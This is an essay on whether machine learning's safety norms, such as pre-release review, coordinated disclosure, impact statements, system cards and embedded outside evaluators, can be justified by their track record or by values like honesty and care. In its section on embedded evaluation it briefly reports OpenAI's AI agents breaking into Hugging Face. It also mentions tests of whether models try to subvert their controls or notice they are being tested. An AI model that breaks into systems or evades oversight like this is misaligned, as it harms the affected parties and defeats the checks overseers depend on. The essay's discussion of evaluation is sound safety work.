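# Can machine learning's inherited safety norms be justified by their track record?

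## What the safety habits are and how researchers came to share them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It underlies chatbots, image generators and most other systems that people now call AI. Researchers in the field publish fast, and much of their work reaches the public as a preprint, blog post or code before any journal has reviewed it. Since about 2019 they have also come to share expectations, called safety norms or habits, about how to avoid causing harm with their work. Most of these habits began when no law required them, and people who joined the field recently have usually learned them from older colleagues.

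### Five habits

Pre-release review is any check of a paper or model for possible harm before its makers publish it. Suppose a team can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech. Before the team publishes its paper, a colleague from outside the team asks who might misuse the method and whether to release the code too. According to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, the check can range from a list that one researcher works through alone to an approval process with several stages. Its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) also suggested alternatives to blocking a risky paper, such as cutting a passage or sharing the code only with vetted people.

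In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in another party's product tells the maker privately first, and publishes after a fix or a deadline. For example, a student who discovers that a certain phrasing makes a chatbot print other users' messages would write to the company that runs it and wait before posting the finding. The time between the private report and publication is called the disclosure window, and in computer security it is commonly 90 days.

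In staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many, and watches for harm between steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that writes text. Partnership on AI lists related methods separately. In delayed release, researchers hold the work until protective measures are in place. In timed release, they announce the date in advance, and in evented release, they wait for an outside event, such as a rival group coming close to the same result. All these methods are meant to make misuse harder and to buy time, but none keeps a determined person out permanently.

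An impact statement is a passage in a research paper about the work's possible social consequences. In a paper on altering video, the authors might write that film studios could use the method to swap actors' faces, that others could use it to make fake sexual images of real people, and that software exists to detect the altered videos. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, asked for such statements in 2020. Partnership on AI proposed, as a rule of thumb, that authors write longer statements for larger contributions, and that a sentence citing someone else's fuller discussion may be enough for a small advance.

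A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, published at the model's release. It might include the share of dangerous chemistry questions that the model refused to answer. System cards therefore consist mostly of measurements, unlike impact statements, which are mostly forecasts.

### Where the habits came from

Biosecurity and computer security routinely deal with information that could hurt others, and both fields had developed rules for publishing it. Partnership on AI wrote in 2021 that machine learning researchers had had less time to do the same because their field had advanced so quickly. They tried their own approaches in quick succession: the staged release of GPT-2, the NeurIPS statements, and in 2021 a NeurIPS checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact.

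Machine learning researchers took coordinated disclosure from computer security, and the idea of matching precautions to danger from biology. Molecular biologists agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference to limit their own gene-splicing experiments, and laboratories now sort their work into biosafety levels, each with its own containment rules. Partnership on AI suggested a similar scale for machine learning, on which a technique for impersonating people, for example, would get extra scrutiny. The review board came from medical research ethics. In the United States, institutional review boards check that federally funded research protects its participants, and some companies have set up roughly similar internal reviews.

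Some of the safety habits that machine learning borrowed from other fields fit it poorly. Coordinated disclosure works when somebody can repair the flaw. Partnership on AI pointed out that there is nobody obvious to notify when the danger is that anyone can now make realistic fake video, because the weakness is in human eyesight. Ethics boards protect the participants in a study and generally act before it starts, whereas a machine learning review mostly concerns other people whom the finished model might affect later, and it often happens only at publication.

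The fields that machine learning borrowed from had not settled their own arguments either. The US advisory board on biosecurity once recommended cutting parts of some research, then reversed itself after the scientists revised the manuscript. In 2018 a journal published a method for making horsepox virus, over the objections of microbiologists who feared it could help someone bring back smallpox. All this limits how far the norms' history in other fields can justify them in machine learning. If coordinated disclosure has protected software users, that is evidence for the machine learning version only where the maker can likewise fix the product before the flaw is made public.

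### How a newcomer picks them up

An inherited norm is one that researchers learn from those before them, often without hearing the original reasons for it. In 2021 researchers had few such norms to inherit. Partnership on AI had met with people from across the field for two years and found no consensus. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were outside their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what, if anything, to do. The organisation addressed its advice to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals, which are also the sources from which newcomers are most likely to learn habits.

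A doctoral student may first learn to think about how a project could be used when a supervisor asks about it at an early meeting. Conferences have a stronger influence because publication leads to jobs, tenure and grants, so students fill in the box on social impact when the submission form has one. Partnership on AI urged conferences to provide sample statements, which give beginners a place to start and presumably also text to copy. In companies, the habit is built into a procedure that requires a particular person to sign off before a release. Companies rarely publish the details of these reviews, so outsiders may know that a review took place without knowing what it examined. Many researchers hold posts at both a university and a company, so they can carry habits from one to the other.

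Researchers can pick up a safety habit without learning the reasons for it. Partnership on AI, for example, told researchers that nobody expected impact statements to catch every possible harm, and that writing them was practice through which the skill of foreseeing harm would slowly grow. A student who sees only a blank box on a form learns none of this, and may well take the statement for a declaration that she has thought of everything. The organisation itself warned of a false sense of security.

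Something similar can happen to reviewers. The advice in 2021 was for reviewers to judge how seriously authors had engaged with the risks, and to leave the decision whether to publish to a separate panel. The reason was that authors who expect punishment for naming a danger will leave it out. A reviewer who inherits the task without the reason can easily mark down the paper that is frankest about its risks.

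Partnership on AI also warned that badly made policies would feel like box-ticking, and that people would follow rules without engaging with their purpose. Even where this has not happened, someone who does not know why a rule exists cannot tell when the reason for it no longer applies.

### Outsiders inside the laboratories

By late 2026, system cards are routine at the leading laboratories, and outside evaluators have begun to work inside some of these laboratories. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would do comparable work there.

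Embedded evaluation is the newest of the habits, and the reasons for it are still easy to see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) defines an embedded evaluator as someone who works inside the company, observes models during training, follows decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talks to staff. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that this is too late. It argued that some of the worst failures may happen while a laboratory is using a model internally, long before public release, that many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around a model as on the model itself, and that models may notice they are being tested. Its example was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face,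 a platform for sharing models, by OpenAI's AI agents. The trouble arose much too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it.

The terms of access differ a good deal. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access*, an article in Ukrainian, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, so AI safety is still borrowing practices from other fields.

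The visits at OpenAI are shorter. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people have four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and they have secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

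NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several safety researchers thought this was much less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that no standards for such work exist yet. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September.

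There is also a dispute over how much of what evaluators learn can be shared with others. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy within a week.

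### Two answers to one question

A new researcher at a laboratory wants to post a finished paper, but her manager tells her that it must first go through a two-week review. When she asks why, he might answer, "It has prevented harm," or he might answer, "This is how careful people work." The first answer is a justification from results: researchers should keep a norm because following it has led to better outcomes than the alternatives. To support it, he would need cases in which review caught a problem, and some idea of what happened where nobody reviewed. His own experience is unlikely to include enough cases, so he needs the collective track record, meaning the pooled outcomes, good and bad, of everyone who has followed the norm. The second answer is a justification from values: researchers should keep the norm because it expresses or honours something that matters, in this case care for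 the people the work may affect. He can give this answer without statistics, but he should still explain why care requires two weeks of review when an afternoon's conversation might be enough.

It matters which answer he gives, because she can hold him to it. If he appeals to results, and review has never found anything in papers like hers, she has a fair argument for an exemption. If reviewed papers did as much harm as similar unreviewed ones, the rule itself would be hard to defend by its results. Neither finding would refute the appeal to care, though someone who relied on it might start to feel uneasy. The appeal to care is weaker if the reviewers sign without reading, because the review then expresses little care, even in a year when no paper does any harm.

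A case for a safety habit based on its results can only be as good as the records that laboratories let others see, and the redactions in METR's report make that case harder to establish. A case based on values can begin without those records, but it requires showing that the habit serves honesty, care or accountability.

People often defend the same habit by appealing to both values and results, sometimes without noticing. Anthropic appealed to a value when it explained its embedded evaluators partly by saying, "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making." Apollo Research appealed to results when it argued that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. But that was a failure of the older habit. Embedded evaluation is only weeks old and has almost no record of its own.

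## The case from results: measured outcomes and long survival

### One paper and the rule that covers it

Suppose the researcher who must wait two weeks for review replies that her paper is about compressing photographs and could hardly hurt anyone, so the delay would do no good. She may be right. Her manager can agree and still ask her to wait, because an objection about one paper doesn't refute his claim that the rule prevents harm.

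In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls argued that justifying a practice is separate from justifying an act under it. He imagined a boy asking why a certain man went to jail yesterday. The father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people jail each other at all, the father talks about keeping everyone safe. A legislator deciding whether to have criminal punishment should consider its likely results, but a judge should consider whether the accused broke the law, and has no authority to jail someone merely because it would be useful.

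Rawls was defending utilitarianism, which judges right and wrong by consequences, against the charge that it would let officials hang an innocent man to stop a wave of crime. He asked what institution would give officials that power, and described one he called "telishment," in which judges and ministers could secretly frame someone whenever they thought society would gain. Although one hanging might look useful, the institution almost certainly would not be, because nobody could check how officials used the power, and citizens would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next.

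The photograph researcher is also, in effect, proposing a general rule that authors skip review whenever they feel sure their work is harmless. To judge that rule by its results, we have to consider what would happen if everyone followed it, including authors who are overconfident or racing a rival.

Her freedom to make an exception depends on what sort of rule this is. A rule, on what Rawls called the summary view, records how earlier cases were decided. Someone who has decided more than once not to tell a dying person how ill he is may turn that decision into a maxim. Anyone may set the maxim aside when a new case looks different. The maxim is still worth having if people make fewer mistakes by following it than by working out each case afresh.

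On the practice view, the rule creates the activity it governs. Someone swinging a bat in a field can't strike out unless they are playing baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole today has not understood the game. Rawls thought promising works the same way. People make promises so that others can plan around them, which would be impossible if the promiser stayed free to do whatever seemed best on the day. The practice allows some excuses, such as extremely severe consequences, and a change of circumstances can release someone, but thinking it best on the whole to break the promise is not an excuse.

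In machine learning, asking a colleague to look over a risky paper is mostly a rule of thumb, but coordinated disclosure is closer to promising, because a company that receives a private report plans its repair around the publication date. A student who agrees to wait 90 days and publishes after 30 has broken an understanding, even if he judged the risks correctly. He may still argue that the window should be shorter for everybody. Rawls denied that his view favoured existing practices, and wrote that "one can be as radical as one likes" in criticising them. He also thought that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life. Most safety habits therefore probably allow exceptions in principle, and the manager needs some reason to trust the rule over the researcher's judgement.

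### Why many people's cases can outweigh one person's judgement

Serious harm from a research paper is probably rare, and one researcher publishes too few papers to learn much about it from experience. Suppose one voice-copying paper in 200 leads to a serious fraud. A researcher who has published ten such papers has about a 5 per cent chance that any of them did, and she would probably not hear about it. Nearly every author would therefore think papers like hers are harmless, whether or not they are. But a field that has published 2,000 such papers should have about ten cases to study.

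She also gains from a quick answer. Pooling records helps because it adds cases from people who gain nothing from her paper. It helps much less if everyone has the same motive. If laboratories publicise only the reviews that went well, adding records from more laboratories just repeats the error.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, 20 are dangerous, and their authors recognise the danger in 15. If authors who think their papers are safe may skip a two-week review, 985 papers skip it, which saves 1,970 weeks of waiting but lets five dangerous papers out unreviewed. If reviewers would have caught all five, the exemption is worth having only if each does less damage than 394 weeks of delay. If reviewers would have caught only half, the threshold is 788 weeks. All the authors were honest, and 980 of the 985 who skipped review were right about their papers. But none of them could have worked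 out from her own paper whether the exemption was worth having, because that depends on how often authors in general are wrong and how much reviewers catch.

A rule's results can also depend on nearly everyone following it. Allan (2020), in *John Rawls*, recalls a philosophers' example about a Frenchman in wartime England, where gas and electricity are rationed. Almost everyone complies, so a little extra heating would make him more comfortable and do no noticeable damage. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart accepted that the man ought to use the extra fuel if he could keep it secret, and that others ought to punish him if they found out. Allan objects to this two-facedness, and the same objection applies to a researcher who praises review in public and quietly skips it. On Rawls's approach, she would have to defend an exemption that everyone could know about and use.

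Still, she knows things about her paper that no pooled record contains. If all the recorded cases concern copied voices, she can learn little from them about compressed photographs. A sensible laboratory would then narrow the rule by publicly exempting compression papers, and record the results of the exemption.

### What a record has to contain

A pooled record has to meet four conditions before it can justify a norm. Suppose there are 200 papers on voice cloning. Half the teams sent their papers to review, and criminals later used methods from two of the reviewed papers and six of the others. Review seems at first to have reduced misuse.

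Someone must define the outcome before counting cases. "Used" could mean that police found a team's code on a fraudster's laptop, or only that the fraudster copied a voice in a similar way, and the looser definition might raise the count from six to sixty. The definition should also cover harm caused by review. If review delayed a tool for detecting copied voices by a year, the record should include the people the tool would have protected that year.

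Judging a norm by its results also requires a comparison with work that did not follow it. The two frauds found in reviewed papers mean little without the six found in unreviewed ones. This comparison becomes harder as a norm spreads, because once every conference requires review, there are no similar unreviewed papers left. The best time to collect evidence is while only some conferences have adopted a rule.

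The norm itself must also have caused the difference. Teams that volunteer for review may be cautious enough that they would have kept their code private anyway, and keeping it private may be what stopped the criminals. Assigning papers to review at random would remove this problem. The difference could also be luck. If review had no effect and eight of the 200 papers led to fraud, a result at least this favourable to review would still occur about one time in seven. A record with no frauds raises other statistical problems.

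Finally, present conditions must resemble those the record comes from. Rawls observed that any set of rules assumes background circumstances that nobody can fully state. Testing a finished model just before release made sense when most of the danger began at release. Even an excellent record for such tests would have given little assurance against the Hugging Face break-in, where the trouble began before release.

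These conditions are demanding, and outsiders can seldom check whether a laboratory's record meets them. Without such a record, someone may instead defend a habit by pointing out that it has lasted and arguing that useless habits are usually abandoned.

### Hayek's argument from survival

The economist Friedrich Hayek developed the best-known version of this argument. He was writing about property, contract, honesty and the family, and about how small bands grew into large trading civilisations, not about laboratory procedures. *Hayek on Tradition* (Feser, 2003) sets out and defends his reasoning at length. In outline, it runs as follows.

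1. Different groups follow different rules, which they often adopt by accident or for religious reasons that have little to do with the rules' effects.
2. Some rules help the groups that follow them to survive and prosper, even if nobody in the group knows why.
3. Those groups grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, so their rules spread. Groups with worse rules shrink or change their ways.
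4. A rule that has lasted is therefore likely to do some good.
5. This sorting took place over many generations and in conditions that no single person could survey, so the surviving rules reflect more experience than anyone can put into words.
6. Someone who cannot see the point of an old rule should presume that it has one, and it is up to reformers to show otherwise.

Feser compares a lasting rule to a bird's wing. No bird chose its wings or could explain what they are for, and it would be silly to call a bird irrational for using its wings. Biologists presume that a trait that has survived is useful, or goes along with one that is, unless the evidence suggests otherwise. He also compares old rules to market prices, which reflect the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers. A shopper can act on a price without having any of that knowledge.

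People disliked many of the rules Hayek cared about. According to Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, Hayek thought that these rules were often prohibitions and went against instincts suited to life in small groups. He thought they lasted because the groups that kept them were better able to survive. A safety habit that researchers complain about but never abandon might seem to fit this pattern.

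The argument belongs with the case from results because survival counts in it only as evidence. Feser contrasts it with the view that a custom is valuable simply because it is customary, as when a family visits the same grandmother every Christmas, though another relative would have done as well. Samuel Scheffler and others have argued that traditions can give people reasons in their own right, but that argument appeals to values rather than results.

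An engineer at a laboratory might propose scrapping a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's files, because nobody can tell her why it exists. A follower of Hayek would reply that the rule has lasted through hundreds of releases, that laboratories without it may have suffered leaks and then adopted it, and that her failure to find a reason in one afternoon proves very little.

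### What survival leaves open

David Ramsay Steele's *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection* (1987) points out that the groups in Hayek's theory succeed or fail with all their rules at once. A group's success is therefore poor evidence for any one of its rules. Whitman, who defends Hayek against many of his critics, compares the problem in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* (1998) to genetic hitchhiking, in which a useless or harmful gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one. He suggests that false beliefs about nature may have survived because they came with religions that encouraged useful conduct. Similarly, a leading AI laboratory has talented staff and enormous computing power as well as system cards, so its success does not show how much the system cards contributed.

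Feser replies that a rule with no direct use may still support a useful one, so that removing it would do damage. His main example, which he admits is controversial, is the taboo on homosexuality. He defends it as an indirect support for marriage, relying largely on generalisations about promiscuity and a prediction about how attitudes would spread. The example also shows how little the method rules out, since an ingenious defender could justify almost any rule this way, including a cruel one. Steele had already complained that explanations of customs by their hidden benefits can never fail, because anything benefits someone.

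Even a rule that helped its group may not be the best one available. Whitman explains that evolution would reach the best design only with unlimited time and an unchanging environment. Humans still have an appendix, and one species of gannet lays a single egg although it could raise two chicks. Whitman also quotes the economist Viktor Vanberg, who said that a group that has settled on a coordination rule cannot be relied on to drift towards a better one. The 90-day disclosure window may be an example. Companies and researchers benefit from sharing a standard window, which could keep it at 90 days even if 60 or 120 would protect users better.

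Rules can also spread without doing any good. Steele observes that groups whose fleas, lice and tapeworms are less harmful presumably do better than others, but that nobody concludes that inherited parasites are good for us. Parasites pass between people far faster than populations die out, so a parasite's success depends mainly on how well it spreads. Customs also pass quickly between groups. According to Whitman, a custom must appeal to the people who might adopt it and must not harm their chances of survival too much. After industrialisation, for example, the wish for smaller families spread among European women although it left them with fewer descendants. An impact statement is easy to copy and makes a good impression, which could be enough to spread it through a field even if it prevented no harm.

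Later research gives more support to Hayek's account of how groups compete. Hodgson (1991), in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Evolution*, answered Vanberg's wider criticisms, and Whitman reports Hodgson's view that selection can act on genes, individuals and groups at the same time. *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) describes a revival of such ideas since 1985, when Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published an influential book on culture and evolution. It argues that cultural selection between groups can occur even if the losing groups survive and people move between groups. This makes the third step of Hayek's argument more believable as an account of human history, but it does not help identify which of a successful group's rules helped it succeed.

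Steele thought that most customs develop more like the bicycle did. Designers tried changes and riders kept the ones that worked. Nobody planned the whole process, and it didn't depend on whole societies collapsing. He cited the macaques of Koshima, a Japanese island, where one monkey began washing sweet potatoes in the sea and others copied her because they could see the advantage.

This describes fairly well how machine learning researchers have gone about their safety habits. The important difference is that a rider knows at once when the chain comes off, whereas a reviewer who prevents a disaster sees nothing happen, just like a reviewer who approves a harmless paper. If people cannot tell which habits work, their decision to keep one is weak evidence that it does, and they still need a measured record.

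### Whether machine learning fits the argument

Feser writes of rules that have survived centuries or millennia of human experience. Most of machine learning's safety habits have had only a few years of use. Some derive from older practices in other fields, and that longer history is some evidence in their favor. But Steele warned that a custom may not have the same effect after a group moves it to a new setting, and several of these habits fitted machine learning badly when researchers borrowed them.

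Only a handful of laboratories lead the field, too, and because they share staff and even outside evaluators, Steele would probably regard them as parts of one group. Whitman adds that chance matters more when groups are few. In a small village, a surname can disappear because one man dies, even though the name had no effect on his health. Similarly, if one of five laboratories fails because its product sells badly, its safety habits may disappear too, however good they were.

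Laboratories and conferences copy from each other, so ten organisations with the same habit are not ten independent trials of it. Some of the copying is also superficial. Steele's extreme example is the cargo cults of the Pacific, whose members imitated Western practices based on a mistaken theory of why the West had succeeded. A student who copies the form of a sample impact statement without learning its purpose does something similar on a small scale.

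The most serious difficulty is that Hayek's mechanism favours rules that help the group following them, whereas safety habits are largely meant to protect other people. If criminals use a laboratory's model to rob pensioners, the pensioners bear most of the loss, and the laboratory may go on growing. Lawsuits and lost customers can shift some of that loss back to the laboratory, but perhaps not much. Steele pointed out that a smaller group within a society may lose out even if it benefits everyone, or flourish while doing harm. Competition between laboratories could therefore favour habits that are cheap and reassuring over habits that protect the public. Hayek himself conceded, in a passage quoted by the magazine Regulation (2018), that there is no reason to expect evolved practices to make people happy, and his argument gives little more reason to expect them to keep outsiders safe.

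Long survival is weak evidence that a safety habit works if useless habits survive almost as often. Suppose that half of all new safety habits do some good, and that 80 per cent of the good ones last seven years. If only 20 per cent of the useless ones last as long, a habit that has survived has an 80 per cent chance of being good. If 70 per cent of the useless ones last, that chance falls to about 53 per cent, barely above the initial 50 per cent. Since these habits spread easily and people rarely notice them failing, 53 per cent seems closer to the truth.

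### Who has to prove what

Hayek claimed only that understanding cultural evolution tends to "shift the benefit of the doubt to established rules". He did not think that survival makes a rule good. In a passage that Reason's *The Moral Glue* (1988) quotes, he remarked that cockroaches have survived too, and that this gives them no moral value. On this reading, when two people disagree about a long-standing habit and neither has evidence, the one who opposes the habit has to produce some.

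Defenders of tradition differ over how much evidence a reformer should need. In a 2003 article, Feser argues that it is hardly possible to prove that a rule has no function, so in his view a reformer can succeed only by showing that the rule conflicts with a more basic rule of the same tradition. A researcher could sometimes do this. For example, if reviewers mark authors down for naming risks, the practice conflicts with the honesty that impact statements are supposed to encourage. But as a general standard, this would protect a useless habit forever, provided it was consistent with the rest of the tradition. Feser takes a milder view in a later blog post (2009), where he treats a traditional practice as innocent until proven guilty and accepts that the proof is sometimes quick and easy.

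The milder version suits machine learning better, though even its presumption should be slight. Hayek's case for deferring to old rules was strongest where nobody had designed them or could say what they did. People designed most of machine learning's safety habits, and organisations such as Partnership on AI published their reasons. The engineer who wants to scrap the two-person rule should therefore spend some time looking for the reason behind it, by asking whoever introduced it and checking whether other laboratories have had leaks. She has done enough to overcome the presumption if she finds a reason that no longer applies or a fair comparison in which the rule made no difference.

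Hayek's caution is useful as a guide to how to make changes. The blog Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) quotes a 1970 lecture in which he said that a social scientist may question every one of a society's values, but never all of them at once. A conference that doubted the worth of impact statements could drop them for a random half of its submissions and leave its other checks alone. It could then compare submissions with and without the statements, and most arguments about these habits lack such a comparison. Whitman notes that gradual change cannot be a universal rule, because a much better arrangement might require changing many things together. Hayek's reply was that people rarely know enough to recognise such an arrangement in advance. That is a good reason for caution about overturning customs that have lasted for centuries, but a much weaker one in machine learning,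 where the present arrangements are so recent.

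## The case from values: what the habits stand for

The manager's other answer to the researcher was that this is how careful people work. In its strongest form, this view is that some ways of handling a risky finding treat other people carelessly or dishonestly, and that a researcher who uses them wrongs those people even if nothing bad happens. Suppose the student who found the phrase that makes a chatbot print other users' messages had posted it online the same evening, and the company happened to fix the flaw before anyone exploited it. In a pooled record, this would count as a case where ignoring the norm did no harm. Most people would still think the student had treated those users badly.

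But a judgement about one student's conduct is not yet a reason to follow whatever habits older colleagues pass on.

### Scheffler's dilemma

Samuel Scheffler described this difficulty in his essay "The Normativity of Tradition", excerpted at length in God and the Good Life's *Scheffler*, a page for a philosophy course at the University of Notre Dame. Suppose a laboratory reviews papers before release because it always has. Scheffler says the mere fact that people did something in the past is no reason to do it again, or every past act would give us a reason to perform a similar one. If the laboratory instead reviews papers out of care for the people they may affect, then that care is the reason. It applies just as much to a researcher who has never heard of the habit, so mentioning the tradition seems to add nothing.

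Scheffler thinks people can escape this dilemma, and he gives seven reasons they may have for following a tradition. Several fit research norms well, but most of those depend on results.

Traditions help people coordinate. Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, discusses the example of a day of rest, which benefits a community more if everyone takes the same day. A standard disclosure window helps companies and researchers in the same way. Traditions also spare people some deliberation. Scheffler imagines a community where everybody goes to the beach on the same holiday. The roads jam and the beach is crowded, so the coordination itself helps no one, but nobody has to work out how to spend the day. A laboratory with a standing rule about review likewise avoids an argument over each paper. Kumar notes that people who follow a tradition for these advantages are using it as a means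 to something else. Scheffler describes the time-saving habits as ones that have proved successful, and says people should treat them as a "defeasible guide", dropping them when there is good reason to.

Another of his reasons, that a long-standing tradition stores experience, is close to Hayek's argument and has similar weaknesses. Kramm, in *Four epistemic reasons to consult religious traditions*, adds that a tradition has stood the test of time only if its followers let people test it. His counterexample is apartheid South Africa, which imprisoned Nelson Mandela for decades for criticising its political system. If a laboratory's staff can't question the review process without damaging their careers, the laboratory can hardly claim that the process has survived scrutiny.

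The reason that matters most for safety habits is that traditions make values easier to live by. Kumar quotes Scheffler's remark that values are not "self-interpreting". Someone who believes in charity still has to decide when and how to give, and leaving this permanently open can be a burden. A custom about when to give removes that burden. Similarly, a researcher who wants to be careful still has to decide what to do, and the habit of review gives her a definite step to take before she submits a paper. The tradition therefore helps even when its justification comes from the value.

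Kumar objects that the custom is then only a means, and that it loses its point if people give up the value. That seems right, but it does little to weaken this argument for review, because a defender needn't claim that the two weeks matter for their own sake. She does have to claim that the custom helps researchers act with care. That is a factual claim about researchers' conduct rather than the number of frauds prevented, and a laboratory could check it by looking at what its reviewers ask and what authors change in response.

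Loyalty depends least on results. A researcher may report flaws privately because the supervisor who trained her always did so and thought it important. But her loyalty gives no reason to a colleague who trained elsewhere, and it would support a supervisor's bad habits just as well. Kumar also doubts that such loyalty shows anything about the tradition, since the value may lie entirely in the relationship. Scheffler appeals to integrity, arguing that people can absorb a tradition so thoroughly that they come to stand for its values. Kumar makes a similar objection here, that even a keen traditionalist usually identifies with only some of those values, which are then again the real reason. Scheffler also suggests that people may value a tradition much as they value a library or a cathedral, but this hardly suits a habit that dates from about 2019.

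Scheffler explained why people act on tradition but left open whether they should. To show that researchers should keep their safety habits, a defender needs to explain why honesty or care belongs in research.

### Honesty as part of good research

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), gives such an account for honesty. He starts from what he calls a practice, a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards achieve goods that belong to the activity and gradually extend what humans can do. Football and architecture are practices in this sense, but throwing a ball skilfully and bricklaying are not. Physics, chemistry and biology all qualify, so machine learning research presumably does too.

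MacIntyre imagines a bright seven-year-old who has no interest in chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers him 50 cents' worth of candy for playing a game each week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. While candy is his only motive, the child has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time, though, he may come to care about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess demands, and then he would defeat only himself by cheating.

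For a child playing chess, candy is an external good, as money and prestige are for adults. People can get such things in many other ways, and the more one person has, the less there usually is for others. The skill and imagination are internal goods, which people can get only by playing chess or a game very like it. When someone achieves an internal good, the whole community gains. MacIntyre's examples are the painter Turner, who transformed seascapes, and the cricketer W. G. Grace, who did something similar for batting.

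Suppose a researcher's new model beats every rival on a standard test. While writing up the result, she discovers that some of the test questions were in the model's training data, so it had in effect seen the answers. If she says nothing, she may still get the publication and the job. But she set out to learn whether her method works, and she still doesn't know. Reporting the flaw is part of doing the research well, even if the conference rejects her paper and no one would have relied on the inflated score.

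MacIntyre defines a virtue as an acquired quality that people need to achieve internal goods and that tends to enable them to do so. This is an unusual argument from results, because the results cannot be adequately described without the virtues. MacIntyre calls such a means internal to its end. Benjamin Franklin, as MacIntyre reads him, instead recommended the virtues because they lead to success, which anyone can describe without mentioning honesty. On MacIntyre's view, honesty is internal to good research, because any full description of good research includes researchers who report what they found, even where it counts against them. He thinks that practices also need justice, since members must judge each other's work fairly, and courage, since they must sometimes risk their own reputations. A researcher who announces that her own published result was wrong may need courage as much as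 honesty.

The Embassy of Good Science's *Virtues in research integrity*, which uses MacIntyre's definition of virtue, argues that integrity depends on researchers' character as well as on the rules they follow.

The main limit of MacIntyre's account is that internal goods are goods for the people inside the practice. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice is outside it, and the method that fooled her may have met every standard of the field. Hicks and Stapleford's *The Virtues of Scientific Practice* offers material for a partial answer. It applies MacIntyre's ideas to science and suggests that research aims at practical action as well as knowledge, with the balance varying between fields. If one aim of machine learning is to build things that people can safely use, then a chatbot that leaks messages is bad work by the field's own standards. This argument is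 less convincing when the product works perfectly and a criminal uses it to do harm. In that case, a defender of safety habits has to rely on the ordinary duty to take care not to endanger strangers, which researchers share with everyone else.

### Which value each habit serves

Arguments about research ethics often mix concerns that call for different safeguards. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, separate three of them. Research integrity is about whether findings are reliable. Process harms are harms to people while a project is under way, including those whose data it uses, the workers who label the data, and bystanders such as drivers who share the road with an experimental car. Downstream consequences are the effects of other people using the work later.

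Pre-release review is mostly about downstream consequences, and the value claimed for it is care. Medical and behavioural researchers have long accepted a duty of care to the people they experiment on. Extending it to strangers who may one day encounter a finished tool is more recent, and Ashurst and colleagues found little consensus about how far it goes. They suggested that a researcher's responsibility may be greater when the work is close to practical use or makes something very new possible. By that standard, a researcher working on photograph compression owes strangers perhaps an hour's thought, whereas a team that can copy anyone's voice owes them a proper review. Staged release is also based on care.

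Coordinated disclosure, often described as a form of honesty, also expresses care for users. A researcher who tells a company about its flaw is being honest with the company, but she keeps the same information from the public for the next 90 days because users would be in danger if attackers learned of the flaw before the repair. Ashurst and colleagues accordingly discuss this norm under the reduction of downstream harm. Research integrity is a purer form of honesty, in which authors disclose their assumptions, the limits of their data and the conditions under which their claims hold.

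Impact statements require honesty about possible harm. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research expects authors to discuss the harms their work might do and how to reduce them, without speculating excessively. Its ethics guidelines, adapted from those of NeurIPS, allow for rejecting papers on ethical grounds in rare cases but put most weight on transparency, because the line between ethical and unethical research is often unclear. For example, an author who took posts from a public forum without asking their writers should explain why this might be acceptable. The explanation also makes the author accountable, because readers can examine and reject it.

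The value usually claimed for system cards is accountability. Hicks and Stapleford think accountability holds a scientific community together even when its members disagree about what good work is. Rival groups that study gravitational waves may have different standards, but each is open to the others' criticism, and their peers can reward or punish them with money and status. Cosmologists are partly accountable to quantum theorists but not to astrologers. By this standard, a developer that publishes a system card is accountable only if outsiders can question the tests and penalize bad answers, so even an honest card provides little accountability if nobody can check it.

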